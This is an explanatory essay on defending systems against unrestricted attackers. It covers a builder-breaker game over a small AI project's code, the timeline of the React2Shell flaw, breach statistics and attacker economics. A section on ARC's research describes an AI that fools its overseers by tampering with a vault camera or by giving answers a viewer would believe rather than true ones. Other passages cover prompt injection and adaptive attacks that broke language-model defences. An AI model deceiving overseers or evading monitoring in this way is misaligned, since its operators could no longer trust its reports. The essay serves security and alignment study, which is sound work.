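# Security against highly capable attackers and the limits of defending against known exploits

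## The builder-breaker game and the unrestricted attacker

Most computer security relies on experience. After someone breaks into a system, investigators work out how, the maker fixes the fault, and defenders elsewhere start watching for the same method. This seems to stop most attackers, but it is less clear how well it works against those who can find their own methods, such as a leading intelligence service or a very capable AI system.

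The security agencies of the Five Eyes (the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) jointly warned of AI models that can hack into networks on their own, according to Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026). Their advice was mostly standard, but given with more urgency.

### Basic terms

A vulnerability is a flaw in a system that lets someone do what its designers meant to prevent. Suppose a shop's website passes whatever a visitor types into the search box to a database without checking it, and the database treats certain strings as commands. The missing check is the vulnerability. An exploit is a working method of using the vulnerability, in this case a string that makes the database print the customer list. Once defenders have seen that string or read a description of it, it is a known exploit and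 they can block it. The flaw is a zero-day if the maker of the shop software doesn't know about it, or has just learned of it and hasn't had time to fix it.

An attacker model, or threat model, is what the defender assumes the attacker can do, know and spend. A laptop owner might assume a thief who has the machine, ordinary tools and a free week, but not the password. Encrypting the disk protects the data from that thief, but not from one who filmed the owner typing the password. *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future* points out that the difficulty of defending anything depends on which attacker is assumed. It predicts that advanced state hackers will target organisations developing artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the range of human abilities. RAND, an American research institute, grades attackers from amateurs up to the top-priority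 operations of the most capable states. An unrestricted attacker is beyond any such scale, because the defender assumes no limit on methods or resources.

The trusted computing base consists of the parts of a system that must work correctly for its security claim to hold. It includes hardware and firmware (the software built into devices) as well as ordinary software, according to *trusted computing base (TCB)*, a glossary entry from NIST, the US standards institute. For the encrypted laptop, the base includes the encryption program, the processor and the keyboard, but not a printer down the corridor. "Trusted" means that the owner depends on the part, whether or not they have good reason to.

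Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without paying to train it.

### A game over one server

In a builder-breaker game, one side proposes a defence, the other names a way it fails, and the first must revise it. The example below comes from an online discussion of how small projects in AI alignment (the study of making AI systems do what people intend) might protect their work. One participant played both sides. The asset is the project's source code, and the attacker is unrestricted.

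The builder starts with a private project on GitHub, Microsoft's service for storing code. The breaker hacks GitHub, or gets an insider at Microsoft to copy the files. These attacks break the builder's first assumption, that the host is secure and everyone who works there is honest.

So the builder installs GitLab, a similar program that anyone can run for themselves. The breaker asks where it will run. If the builder rents a machine on Microsoft's Azure, the same insider still has access, and the breaker has insiders at the other cloud companies too. Running GitLab this way makes the builder independent of the host only if the owner of the physical machine cannot read what runs on it.

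The builder orders a server to put in rented data centre space. The breaker, who has been watching the builder's orders, intercepts the parcel and adds a hardware backdoor, a hidden way into the machine. The builder had assumed that the server would arrive as the seller sent it.

Next, the builder uses a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, and compares every copper trace on it with the published schematics. This catches the parcel trick, but the breaker now has an insider at Broadcom, which makes the processor. In the story, all of Broadcom's chips contain a backdoor, and the insider gives the breaker access to it. Inspecting the board only helps if the chips do what their documentation describes and nothing else.

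The builder replaces the Broadcom chip with a RISC-V processor whose design is openly published. The breaker sets hardware aside for now and turns to GitLab, a large program that nobody seriously believes is free of zero-days. In every design so far, the builder has assumed that software with no known flaws has no flaws.

The builder admits that GitLab is too big to check line by line and instead runs it in a container, an isolated compartment of the operating system. Only members can reach it, through an encrypted private network. But GitLab depends on many small packages written by other programmers, so the breaker coerces the maintainer of an obscure one into adding a backdoor. The container and private network don't stop this attack because the builder installs the package on purpose, assuming its code is clean.

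The builder then removes the container's internet access to stop the backdoor from sending data out. The breaker replies that a processor gives off radio waves as it works and that a program can shape them into a signal. The builder was wrong to assume that data can leave only through the network.

The builder wraps the server in aluminium foil. The breaker returns to software, this time attacking Linux, the operating system that enforces the container. The container is secure only if Linux is, but Linux has zero-days that an attacker can exploit remotely, and auditing all of it is hopeless.

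In the last full move, the builder runs the software on top of a hypervisor, either Xen or seL4, which is a comparatively small program that splits one computer into several separate ones. One compartment runs GitLab without a network connection, and another runs only a hand-audited program for the private network. The breaker accepts, for the sake of argument, that all the software is now secure, but asks about TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures a large share of the world's chips, because an open processor design helps little unless the factory follows it.

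There the game breaks off. Its player did not know whether the builder can win.

Each of the builder's repairs removed a real dependency, and the trusted computing base changed from a large company with thousands of employees to a few carefully chosen pieces of hardware and software. But it never became empty. The breaker could also avoid whatever the builder had strengthened, switching to software when the builder improved the hardware and back to hardware once the software was in order.

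### Where the method comes from

The roles of builder and breaker come from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Paul Christiano founded to work on the theory of AI alignment. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) described their research as a game in which a builder proposes an algorithm and a breaker describes how it might fail.

The running example is a security system. An AI operates a vault that holds a diamond, and the owners watch through a camera. The AI's plans are too complicated for them to follow, so a plan might swap the diamond for a fake, or tamper with the camera, and still look fine on screen. The owners want to train the AI to tell them when this happens. The builder proposes training it on easy cases, where people are sure of the right answer, hoping it will also answer honestly in hard ones. The breaker describes an AI that has instead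 learned to give whatever answer a person watching the video would believe. Its answers on the easy cases are identical to the honest ones, so training rewards both equally, but it would give the wrong answer about a theft that no human could spot.

The builder may then ask for more detail and argue that the breaker's case is implausible. If the argument succeeds, the breaker has to find another case; otherwise, the builder needs another algorithm. In ARC's version, a proposal must work even in improbable cases, as long as they are logically consistent and physically possible.

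Christiano had described much the same procedure in an earlier post, *My research methodology*, where one plausible story of failure is enough to rule out a proposal. A breaker's story can itself turn out to be implausible, as one of Christiano's did. It involved an AI that predicts the world by simulating it in fine physical detail, but a computer cannot run such a simulation of a world that includes the computer itself. A more complicated version of the story remained plausible. He compares the method with the beginnings of modern cryptography, when researchers told stories about how someone might learn something about a secret, and only gradually turned those stories into exact definitions.

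ARC insisted on the worst case mainly because it feared that a method adequate for human-level AI would break down soon afterwards, with too little time to find another. The same concern applies quite directly to security, since a defender may learn of a new class of attack only by suffering it. The worst case is also often far easier to think about than the realistic one, according to the discussion in *worst case thinking in ai alignment*. A participant in that discussion cautions, however, that in machine learning a solution for the worst case in every respect is usually impossible, and that people may have to assume the worst about only one part of the situation, as they do when they choose an attacker model.

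At the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the method has mainly eliminated proposals. *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, a later overview, lists most of the approaches in the 2021 report as alternatives that the group no longer pursues.

### The form of a security claim

The builder claims that the asset survives every attack the attacker model allows. The breaker claims that at least one of these attacks would succeed. The breaker therefore needs only one example to prove the builder wrong.

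Suppose a defender tests the system against a list *K* of known exploits. Passing the tests establishes that the asset survives every attack in *K*. This establishes the builder's claim only if *K* contains everything in *A*, which it practically never does. A program that accepts 100-byte messages has 256 to the power of 100 possible inputs, a number with 241 digits, and an attacker can try much more than inputs to one program. A repair usually blocks more than the exploit that prompted it, because closing a vulnerability defeats every exploit that relied on it. Coverage therefore grows faster than the list, but it still falls well short of *A*.

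Christiano and colleagues give an example of how this goes wrong. Suppose there are a hundred software vulnerabilities in the vault's camera that a person could think of, given time. An operator who wants to fool the camera thinks for a bit, comes up with numbers 7, 9 and 42, and uses number 9. An observer looking for tampering happens to think of 12, 17 and 90, checks them correctly, and finds nothing. This is the milder case, because the two people are equally able. Christiano and colleagues also imagine an AI that corrupts a computer's memory through a fact about transistors that no human understands, so the attack is not among the hundred.

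Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, points out that one successful break shows that a system is insecure, but no observation can show that an arbitrary system is secure. He concludes that claims that a defence is necessary cannot be refuted, because doing so would require showing that some system without the defence is secure. Claims that a defence is sufficient can be refuted by a single break.

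According to *Guarantees in Security* (2024), this puts security claims in the same position as scientific theories. Karl Popper held that theories advance when observations refute them, and Imre Lakatos argued that even mathematical theorems develop through attempted proofs and counterexamples. The paper suggests that security claims should develop the same way, which would mean playing the builder-breaker game for as long as the field exists.

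It also follows that "secure" has no meaning until someone specifies *A*. A private GitHub project is a reasonable defence against a rival who can't bribe anyone and has no unusual skill, but the breaker above defeated it in one move. Enlarging *A* can only make the builder's claim harder to sustain, and for an unrestricted attacker *A* contains everything that physics permits. The claim is then false for almost anything worth protecting, because if owners can use an asset, an attacker who can kidnap enough of them can reach it the same way they do.

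### How the game can end

The builder's claim consists of a set of attacks, an assertion about every attack in that set, and an asset. The builder can finish in three ways, one for each part of the claim.

The builder can shrink the set by limiting the attacker. If the builder rules out insiders at chip companies and foundries, the breaker's fourth and ninth replies are no longer available. Nearly all practical security relies on limits like this, though they are usually unwritten. The limit has to hold for the people who actually attack the system, and playing the game can't establish that it does.

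Alternatively, the builder can prove the assertion for the whole set of attacks at once. A proof starts from a precise model of the system and the attacker and shows that no attack expressible in that model succeeds, including attacks nobody has thought of. The main technique is formal verification, a machine-checked proof that a program meets a written specification, and seL4 is the best-known operating-system core that has one. The breaker can still attack the model's assumptions. In the server game, once the builder had moved to a small hypervisor, the breaker stopped looking for software flaws and targeted the factory that makes the chip.

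The last way is to remove the asset. Nobody can steal code that the group never wrote down, and no court can order a company to hand over logs that it has already deleted. The claim then holds even against the unrestricted attacker, because there is nothing left to take. But the defender also loses the use of the asset, so a company whose business is running an AI model can hardly delete the weights.

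If the builder does none of these, *A* stays too large to enumerate, each round of repairs deals with finitely many attacks, and the breaker can keep proposing more unless they run out of ideas. ARC more or less accepts that as a stopping point, at least on paper. It aims for an algorithm for which its researchers cannot think of a counterexample despite trying hard. In *My research methodology*, Christiano says he does not expect a literal proof of safety, only convincing arguments and some years of failed attempts to find a flaw. A reader's comment there described a stricter standard, a written argument whose premises are concrete and each highly likely, and Christiano agreed that this would be a further stage. The looser standard is risky for security because a breaker's failure to find an attack is evidence about attackers no more capable than the breaker, and the attacker here is assumed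 to be more capable.

### Are the breaker's moves too cheap?

By the end of the server game, the attacker has insiders at Microsoft, every other cloud provider and Broadcom, reads the builder's orders, opens the builder's post, coerces a programmer, listens for radio signals and has some leverage over TSMC. No known attacker combines all of this, let alone against a small research group's code. Unlike the breaker, real attackers have to spend resources on every step, although *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that AI agents make more attacks worthwhile because they can run many in parallel.

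Letting the attacker make any move also pushes defences in one direction, towards more of them. In the abstract of *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims*, Herley describes a ratchet in which new information, even about a speculative attack, can only increase defences. By his argument, no observation could show that the foil around the server is unnecessary, so the foil stays once somebody has mentioned radio signals. A commenter on the essay *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* makes a similar complaint about alignment research. He says that people who keep assuming speculative dangers end up exploring a tiny and contorted part of the possible solutions, and may reject a simple approach that an experiment could have vindicated. A security team could do the same by spending a year on a custom hypervisor while half the staff reuse their passwords.

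The reply to this complaint is that a breaker who says "I have an insider at Microsoft" is pointing out that the builder's argument assumes, without saying so, that there is no insider. The breaker is not predicting that one exists. *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* illustrates this with a standard worry in alignment, that an AI trained by reward will seize control of the reward signal. Readers come away thinking that researchers confidently expect this. But if somebody proposed a plan that relied on the AI doing so, the breaker would switch sides and ask what happens if it does not, because the aim is to find what an argument depends on.

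The essay lets the builder dismiss an attack as improbable, provided the builder writes this down as an explicit assumption. There should be few such assumptions, since each is one more way to fail. If a design depends on nine independent assumptions, each 95 percent likely to hold, the chance that all of them hold is about 63 percent. A far-fetched attack can also be the only one noticed from a large family of attacks that are each improbable but together too probable to dismiss. Redundancy helps, and the essay proposes measuring it by counting how many assumptions can fail before the whole argument does, though it warns that people can inflate the count by lowering their standards.

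This answers the charge that the breaker is being unrealistic. It is a weaker answer to the ratchet, because a list of assumptions does not tell the builder which ones to spend money on. Replying to the commenter, the essay's author allows that people may treat counterexamples as knockdown arguments when they should go back and examine the discarded options, but attributes this to how they apply the method. That may be right, but a method that people regularly misuse in one direction needs a second step. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has itself moved towards estimating risk numerically. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a plan to estimate how often a model will cause a catastrophe, using an estimator that holds up against an adversary, and to train the model until the estimate is acceptably small. Security testers have long had a more modest procedure, the flaw hypothesis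 methodology. They read a system's documentation, write down every flaw they can imagine, then rank the flaws by how likely each is to exist, how easily an attacker could use it and how much control it would give. The breaker produces only the unranked list, and to rank it a defender has to know something about what real attackers do.

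## How defence against known attacks works and where it stops

Defenders learn what attackers do mostly from records of earlier attacks. Researchers report flaws, governments number and list them, and security firms write rules to detect their use. In late 2025, a flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites, went through all these steps in about two weeks.

### One flaw, from report to repair

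React's Server Components run parts of a web page on the site's server instead of in the visitor's browser. The browser sends the server a message, which the server unpacks into objects its program can use. According to CERT-EU's *Security Advisory 2025-041* (2025), the server did this unsafely, so anyone could run their own code on the server by sending it a specially made message, without logging in. The flaw scored 10 out of 10 on the usual severity scale.

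*CVE-2025-55182* (2025), an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, lists affected versions starting with 19.0.0, which was released in December 2024. So for about a year, every site that used the feature was open to attack by anyone who found the flaw, and the sites' owners had no patch to install and no reason to look for one.

Lachlan Davidson, a security researcher, reported the flaw on 29 November 2025 to Meta's bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Meta confirmed it the next day, and a fix existed by 1 December, according to the timeline from React (2025). The React team then spent two days checking the fix with hosting companies and other projects. During that time the sites were still exposed, and several more organisations knew how to break into them. An intelligence service reading any of those organisations' mail would have got a zero-day for free.

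On 3 December React published the fix, and the flaw became public as CVE-2025-55182. A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number is a shared name that lets site owners, governments and makers of scanning tools be sure they mean the same flaw. The fix protected sites that installed it, but the rest were worse off than the day before, because anyone could now compare the old code with the new and see what had been wrong.

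Researchers at Amazon's cloud business reported on 4 December that attacks began within hours of the vulnerability's announcement. SC Media's *React2Shell lands on CISA's KEV list* names two Chinese state-sponsored groups among the attackers, Earth Lamia and Jackpot Panda. According to Davidson (2025), in *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)*, the first genuine public exploit appeared about 30 hours after the announcement. The earliest attackers must therefore have either worked out their own exploit or tried published ones that didn't work. Once the genuine exploit was public, attackers no longer needed the skill to write one.

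Site owners who couldn't update immediately could use a web application firewall as a stopgap. These firewalls inspect requests before they reach a site, and several firewall companies quickly added rules to block requests that looked like the exploit. *Critical Remote Code Execution Vulnerability in React Server Components (CVE-2025-55182)*, a notice from Bangladesh's government response team, BGD e-GOV CIRT, recommended these rules to anyone who had to wait. Such a rule is a detection signature, a description of what a known attack looks like. A site that relies on it remains exposed to an attacker who finds a way to write the request that doesn't fit the description.

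On 5 December the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added the flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, which by design lists a flaw only after attackers have used it. US federal civilian agencies must fix listed flaws by a deadline, which for this one was 12 December, according to the copy of the entry at GCVE (2025). Official notices also lagged a little. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *React security advisory (AV25-804)* (2025) at first reported no proof of exploitation and later needed an update.

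Installing the fix keeps new attackers out but doesn't remove one who is already inside, so CISA's entry also advises owners to check for signs of a break-in. Several unrelated groups got in. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), the annual report of Google's incident-response firm, links the flaw to multiple campaigns, one of which used a cryptocurrency miner among its tools.

On 11 December React (2025) announced more vulnerabilities in the same packages, which could let attackers crash a server or read its source code. The versions released to fix the original flaw were also affected, so a site that had updated promptly on 3 December had to update again. React noted that further vulnerabilities are commonly found after a critical flaw.

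This case was fairly lucky, because a researcher seems to have found the flaw before any attacker did. The three vulnerabilities that attackers exploited most often in Mandiant's 2025 investigations were all zero-days, in business software from SAP, Oracle and Microsoft. At least four groups probably used the SAP flaw before the company issued a patch in April, and another six used it afterwards. For the flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint, the counts were at least two groups before the patch and three more after. Few attackers know about a flaw before a patch exists, but no owner can fix it yet. Once the patch is out, many more attackers know about the flaw, and each owner's safety depends on how quickly they install the patch.

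### How defenders reuse past attacks

The simplest signatures match a file exactly. Security software computes a short fingerprint of each file and compares it with the fingerprints of known malware. If the attacker changes a single byte, the fingerprint no longer matches. Better signatures look for a characteristic stretch of code, which survives small changes but not a complete rewrite. Mandiant came across 224 malware families in its 2025 investigations, 126 of which it had first tracked that year. A signature from 2024 would have caught those 126 only if they shared code with older malware. Some intruders use almost no malware and work with the administration tools already on the victim's machines, so there is little for a signature to match.

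Behavioural rules flag suspicious actions. A rule might raise an alarm when a web server opens a command prompt, or when one account downloads ten thousand documents overnight. Such rules can catch an intruder who came in through a zero-day, because what intruders do after getting in is often familiar. This is probably the best argument for defence based on experience. But each rule is based on how earlier intruders behaved or on what is normal for that network, and a patient intruder can copy normal activity to avoid raising an alarm.

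Detection rules also depend on monitoring data. Routers and other devices at the edge of a network usually can't run monitoring software, and espionage groups choose them for that reason. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that intruders using a tool called BRICKSTORM stayed inside networks for nearly 400 days. Organisations commonly delete their logs after 90 days, so by the time they find such an intruder, they have already deleted the record of how the intruder got in.

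ATT&CK is a public catalogue of attackers' techniques that MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, compiles from reports of real intrusions. The React attack belongs under "exploit public-facing application", which is broad enough to cover future flaws too. Defenders use the catalogue to check which techniques they would notice. This is more useful than a list of known malicious files, since attackers change their techniques less often than their programs. But the catalogue contains only techniques that somebody has reported. If a team can detect 90 percent of them, nobody knows what share of all existing techniques that represents.

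In a penetration test, an organisation hires people to break in and report how they did it. Good testers do find new flaws, but they usually have a few weeks and rules about what they may touch, so they start with what has worked elsewhere. Testers adopt new techniques after attackers do. Kutscher says Mandiant's testers are now adding techniques such as prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI system will read.

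Compliance lists, which tell an organisation what an auditor will check, depend most directly on past attacks. The Center for Internet Security (CIS), a non-profit that publishes one of the best-known lists, has contributed to Verizon's annual report on data breaches for 13 years (CIS, *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, 2026). CIS in turn uses the report to inform its list (CIS, *Episode 188*, 2026). Using data on past breaches is a sensible way for a hospital or shop with a limited budget to decide what to do first, but the list does not reflect a new kind of attack until it has hurt enough organisations to show up in the data.

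### Measures that don't need to recognise the attack

Some defences work whether or not anyone has seen the attack before. They take away things that many different exploits need.

Memory randomisation defends against a known type of attack. Many exploits corrupt a program's memory so that the program jumps to an address the attacker chooses, which requires the attacker to know where things are in memory. Modern operating systems therefore load each program at a random position. With 28 random bits there are about 268 million possible positions, and a wrong guess usually crashes the program. The attacker now needs a second flaw to find the right addresses, but a flaw that reveals a single address can be enough to work out the rest, because the pieces of a program move together.

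Sandboxing confines a program that handles dangerous material. A web browser, for example, processes each page in a compartment with very few rights, so an attacker who takes over the compartment needs another exploit to get out. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), a review by Google's threat analysts, found that the escapes it examined from 2025 went through Windows, Android or the software for a particular graphics chip, all of which the sandbox has to trust. None was a general attack on the browser's sandbox. The breaker made the same kind of move in the server game.

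Some evidence suggests that the extra work matters. Browsers accounted for less than a tenth of the zero-days that Google counted in 2025, far fewer than in 2021 and 2022. Charrier and colleagues take this fall as a sign that hardening works, but also say that attackers have become better at hiding. Several attacks on phones required a chain of three or more vulnerabilities. Other attackers needed only one because they sought less access, such as the contents of one app rather than control of the phone.

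Memory-safe programming languages, such as Rust and Java, prevent a program from reading or writing memory it should not access. A program written entirely in one of them should be free of memory-corruption flaws, including undiscovered ones. Memory corruption made up roughly 35 percent of Google's 2025 zero-days, so eliminating it would be a large gain, but about 65 percent would remain. Many of those were mistakes in checking input or permissions, which no language prevents. React, for example, is written in JavaScript, which is memory-safe, but it still had a flaw with the highest possible severity score.

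Least privilege means giving each person and program only the access they need. An attacker who used the React flaw got whatever rights the web server had, which, depending on the site, might cover only a folder of public pages or include the password to the customer database. But some programs need a lot of access to do their job. The SAP, Oracle and Microsoft products that attackers exploited most in 2025 hold companies' financial records and internal documents, which is presumably why attackers target them. Similarly, a program that runs an AI model has to be able to read the model's weights.

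All four measures make an attack harder but not impossible. An attacker who has to chain three zero-days together needs more skill, time and luck than one who needs a single flaw. Many will give up, but a leading intelligence service may already have all three.

### The figures for 2025

The latest editions of the main annual counts of breaches came out in 2026 and cover roughly the year before. Verizon, the American telecoms company, collects breach reports from police forces, response firms and others. Attackers started by exploiting a vulnerability in 31 percent of breaches, according to Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026). Exploitation overtook stolen passwords and other credentials for the first time in 19 years. Mandiant puts the share at 32 percent and has ranked exploits first for six years running.

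The two numbers agree less closely than they appear to. Mandiant calculates its share only from cases in which investigators could tell how the attacker got in, and it counts an exploit only if the flaw has a CVE number. An intruder who used an unrecorded flaw and then removed the traces would not be counted in the 32 percent.

Across 13,000 organisations, the median time to patch a vulnerability fully rose from 32 days to 43, and the share of flaws in CISA's catalogue that organisations had completely fixed fell from 38 percent to 26, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). One reason is that organisations had more to patch. The median organisation had 50 percent more of these flaws to deal with than a year earlier, SecurityWeek (2026) reports.

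The company that supplied much of the patching data reports a shorter median. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) puts the time from detecting a flaw to closing it at 9 days, unchanged from before. The two figures probably measure different things. Abbasi's data covers individual instances, meaning one flaw on one machine, while Verizon seems to count a flaw as closed only when an organisation has fixed it everywhere, which a single forgotten server can delay for weeks. Four weeks after CISA listed a flaw, 35 percent of instances were still open, up from 27 percent the year before.

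In Abbasi's longer series, the total number of instances grew from 68.7 million to 527.3 million over four years. Defenders became better at patching, and the share still open after four weeks fell from about 45 percent to 35, but the number still open grew about sixfold, from 31 million to 184 million. These figures call for some caution, because Abbasi's employer, Qualys, sells automated patching and some of the growth may come from its scanners covering more machines.

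Kutscher puts the mean time of exploitation at 7 days before the patch is released, and concludes that exploitation before a patch is now routine. The mean alone can't establish this, because it would be the same if attackers exploited nine flaws five days after the patch and a tenth 115 days before it. The zero-days in SAP, Oracle and Microsoft software are better evidence for his conclusion. Attackers were inside Oracle customers' systems by 9 August 2025, weeks before a patch existed.

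Google counted 90 zero-days in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. It defines a zero-day as a flaw that attackers used before a patch was publicly available. Of the 2025 zero-days, 43 were in products for businesses. For the first time, Google attributed more zero-days to commercial surveillance vendors, companies that sell hacking tools to governments and other customers, than to states' own espionage groups. It attributed nine to financially motivated criminals. An organisation with a good deal of money can therefore now attack with a zero-day without having its own researchers.

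These counts exclude attacks that nobody noticed. All 90 of Google's zero-days now have patches, so somebody caught each one and told the maker. Google attributed five zero-days to North Korean groups in 2024 and none in 2025. The groups may have stopped using zero-days, or they may have used them without getting caught.

Mandiant's figures give an idea of how much detection depends on luck. Only 52 percent of the organisations it helped in 2025 had discovered the break-in themselves. Outsiders such as the police told another 34 percent, and 14 percent heard from the attacker, typically in a ransom note, which a spy wouldn't send. The median intrusion went unnoticed for 14 days, down from 416 in 2011, but the median for espionage was 122 days. That figure covers only the spies who were eventually detected, so the data are less reliable for the attackers who matter most here than for criminals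 who are easy to notice.

### What a quiet record is worth

By Herley's argument, a company that has followed all the advice and gone five years without a break-in still can't conclude that it is secure, because a claim of security has no end date and a break-in could come in the sixth year. Herley mentions that he had used a password of six lowercase letters at a large online shop for fifteen years without incident. His experience neither shows that the password is good nor supports the usual advice against such passwords.

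Practitioners reply that they treat security as a matter of degree and try to improve it. A patched server is safer than an unpatched one, even if neither is safe from every attacker. Phyllis Lee of CIS similarly says in Help Net Security's report that organisations that concentrate on proven controls and prompt fixes are better placed to reduce risk.

Herley asks what observation would count against this reply. If people who use a measure suffer fewer attacks than people who don't, that supports the claim. But if the two groups do equally well, a defender of the measure can always explain why. The measure may be a backup, like lifeboats, which make no difference until the ship sinks. Attackers may have found an easier way in for now. Or the attack may be too rare to measure. If it hits one user in a million each year, comparing a million users who have the measure with a million who don't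 will turn up one or two victims, too few to support a conclusion. Each of these explanations may well be true, but if a defender always accepts one of them, no result can show that a measure is useless.

Password advice is an example of Herley's ratchet. A person who used a different, moderately strong password for each of 100 accounts would have to memorise 4,525 random bits, about as much as the first 1,362 digits of pi. Almost nobody can do this, but without tests it is hard to say which advice to drop. Herley cites a survey in which 231 security experts disagreed widely about which recommendations matter most.

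His solution is to say in advance when a measure should make a visible difference. "Patching improves security" is too vague to be proved wrong, but somebody with Verizon's data could check the prediction that companies that fix listed flaws within a week will suffer fewer break-ins through those flaws than companies that take two months. This gives the practitioners a good answer for common attacks, which produce thousands of cases to compare. The answer is much weaker for a top intelligence service, because it attacks few organisations and the victims often don't know, so nobody has the two groups to compare. Whether a measure helps against such a service remains largely a matter of judgement.

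### Defences that met an adaptive attacker

Machine learning research offers something closer to an experiment. The defender publishes a defence and its test results, and other researchers can then attack the same system and publish their own results, so undetected attacks are not a concern.

Much of this work concerns image classifiers, programs that label what a picture contains. By 2013, researchers had found that changes to a picture too small for a person to notice could make a classifier mislabel it. Researchers then proposed many defences and typically reported that the known attacks no longer worked.

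In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined all nine defences from a leading conference that claimed, without a mathematical proof, to withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the system. Seven of them owed their good results at least partly to an effect that confused the standard attacks without making the classifier much more reliable. The researchers designed attacks for each defence, and broke six of the seven completely and the other one partly.

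The field partly learned from this, and it became normal for inventors to attack their own defence with methods adapted to it before publishing. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and Madry examined thirteen newer defences and got past all of them, even though the inventors had tried to run such tests. Apparently people are not very good at attacking their own work, even when they know they should. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues similarly reported in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) that they had overcome twelve recent defences for language models. The inventors of most of these defences had originally claimed near-perfect results.

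Twenty of the 22 classifier defences in the first two papers failed at least partly against attackers who knew how they worked. These attackers were academics and industry researchers with much the same training and equipment as the people whose defences they broke.

This failure rate does not apply directly to ordinary computer systems. Image classifiers are unusually fragile, and the researchers had a complete copy of each system and could try as often as they liked without setting off an alarm. An attacker on the internet normally has neither advantage, but a capable one may be able to get both. Charrier and colleagues describe Chinese-linked intruders who went after technology companies' intellectual property in 2025, possibly including source code and development documents. An attacker who has these can look for new flaws on their own computers, where the maker's alarms can't detect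 the search.

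## Why defence against known attacks suffices against most attackers

The player of the server game didn't know why conventional defence works as well as it seems to, and wondered whether highly motivated attackers with enough resources might not exist.

Mandiant's espionage cases show that highly capable attackers exist, but there are few of them. Most other attackers want money, and they can't make any from most of the people whose systems they could break into.

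Florêncio and Herley (2011) proposed this explanation in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, where they asked why so many careless people come to no harm. In surveys they cite, 90 percent of people reused passwords across accounts, and about 20 percent had used a pet's name or a significant date as a password. Yet by estimates at the time, fewer than 5 percent of users had an account hijacked each year.

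### Weakest links and averages

Security is only as strong as its weakest link when one attacker wants to get into one particular person's account. The attacker compares the cost of each method with its chance of success and picks the best, so a single neglected weakness can decide the outcome. But as Herley points out in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, the two billion people then using the internet couldn't each have had a personal attacker, since they would have outnumbered even two million criminals a thousand to one.

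Most criminals therefore choose a method and try it on as many people as they can, so their profit depends on the average return. Each person who resists lowers that average, which Florêncio and Herley call a sum-of-efforts defence. If enough people resist, the attack loses money and criminals stop using it, which protects careless people too.

Suppose 1 percent of people use their dog's name as their banking password, and a script can find the dog's name online for 1 percent of people and the bank username for 1 percent. If these conditions are independent, all three hold for one person in a million. A hundred criminals who try the same trick will get into the same accounts and have to share the money. If each account holds $100, each criminal makes an average of a ten-thousandth of a cent per person tried.

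The need for volume also explains why defenders can concentrate on known attacks. An attack that is profitable only in bulk must reach many people, and Herley notes that such attacks are very visible, which alerts both defenders and rival criminals. A zero-day used on a million people would not stay unknown for long. The first victims still suffer, but by the time the attack reaches most people, a patch or a detection rule may well be available.

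### Working out the profit

Florêncio and Herley add up the attacker's expected gains over everyone attacked and subtract the cost. If all the targets are alike, this simplifies to:

profit = *N*(*s* × *g* − *c*) − *F*

*N* is the number of targets, *s* the share of attempts that succeed, *g* the gain from each success, *c* the cost of each attempt, and *F* the fixed cost of setting up, such as the price of an exploit.

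Suppose a criminal spends $20,000 setting up a scam and another 5 cents on each of a million people. One person in a thousand falls for it and loses $100. The criminal takes in an average of 10 cents per person and makes a profit of $30,000.

Now suppose 400 of those 1,000 victims, or one in 2,500 of the people targeted, start using a password manager that won't fill in their details on a fake site. The success rate drops from 0.10 to 0.06 percent, the average gain drops to 6 cents, and the campaign loses $10,000. A criminal who can foresee this won't start, so the other 600 keep their money without changing their behaviour.

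The criminal could make up the loss by adding targets, since with an average gain of 6 cents per target the campaign breaks even at two million targets. If the success rate falls below 0.05 percent, however, each extra target costs more than it brings in. A bank can also make the campaign unprofitable without its customers' help. If it reverses half the thefts in the original campaign, the average gain falls to 5 cents and the criminal loses the whole $20,000.

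These margins are thin. A scam that brings in ten times its costs would still be profitable after the same drop, which is presumably why spam persists.

### One target worth a billion dollars

Now suppose there is only one target, and success is worth $1 billion to the attacker. If the chance of success is still 0.06 percent, the average gain is $600,000. After spending $20,000 on setup and $100,000 on the attempt, the attacker makes an average profit of $480,000. The success rate that made the bulk campaign unprofitable therefore doesn't make this attack unprofitable. But almost every such attempt fails, so the attack suits only someone who can afford a long run of losses.

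The attacker can also spend money to raise the chance of success above 0.06 percent. Suppose $10 million spent on custom tools, bribes and months of study raises it to 10 percent. The average gain is then $100 million, or $90 million after expenses. To make a $10 million operation unprofitable, the defender would have to keep its chance of success below 1 percent.

That is much harder than it sounds. In the scam, one method was tried on a million people and 0.06 percent fell for it. Here the attacker studies one target before choosing a method, so the weakest link matters again and other people's precautions no longer protect the target.

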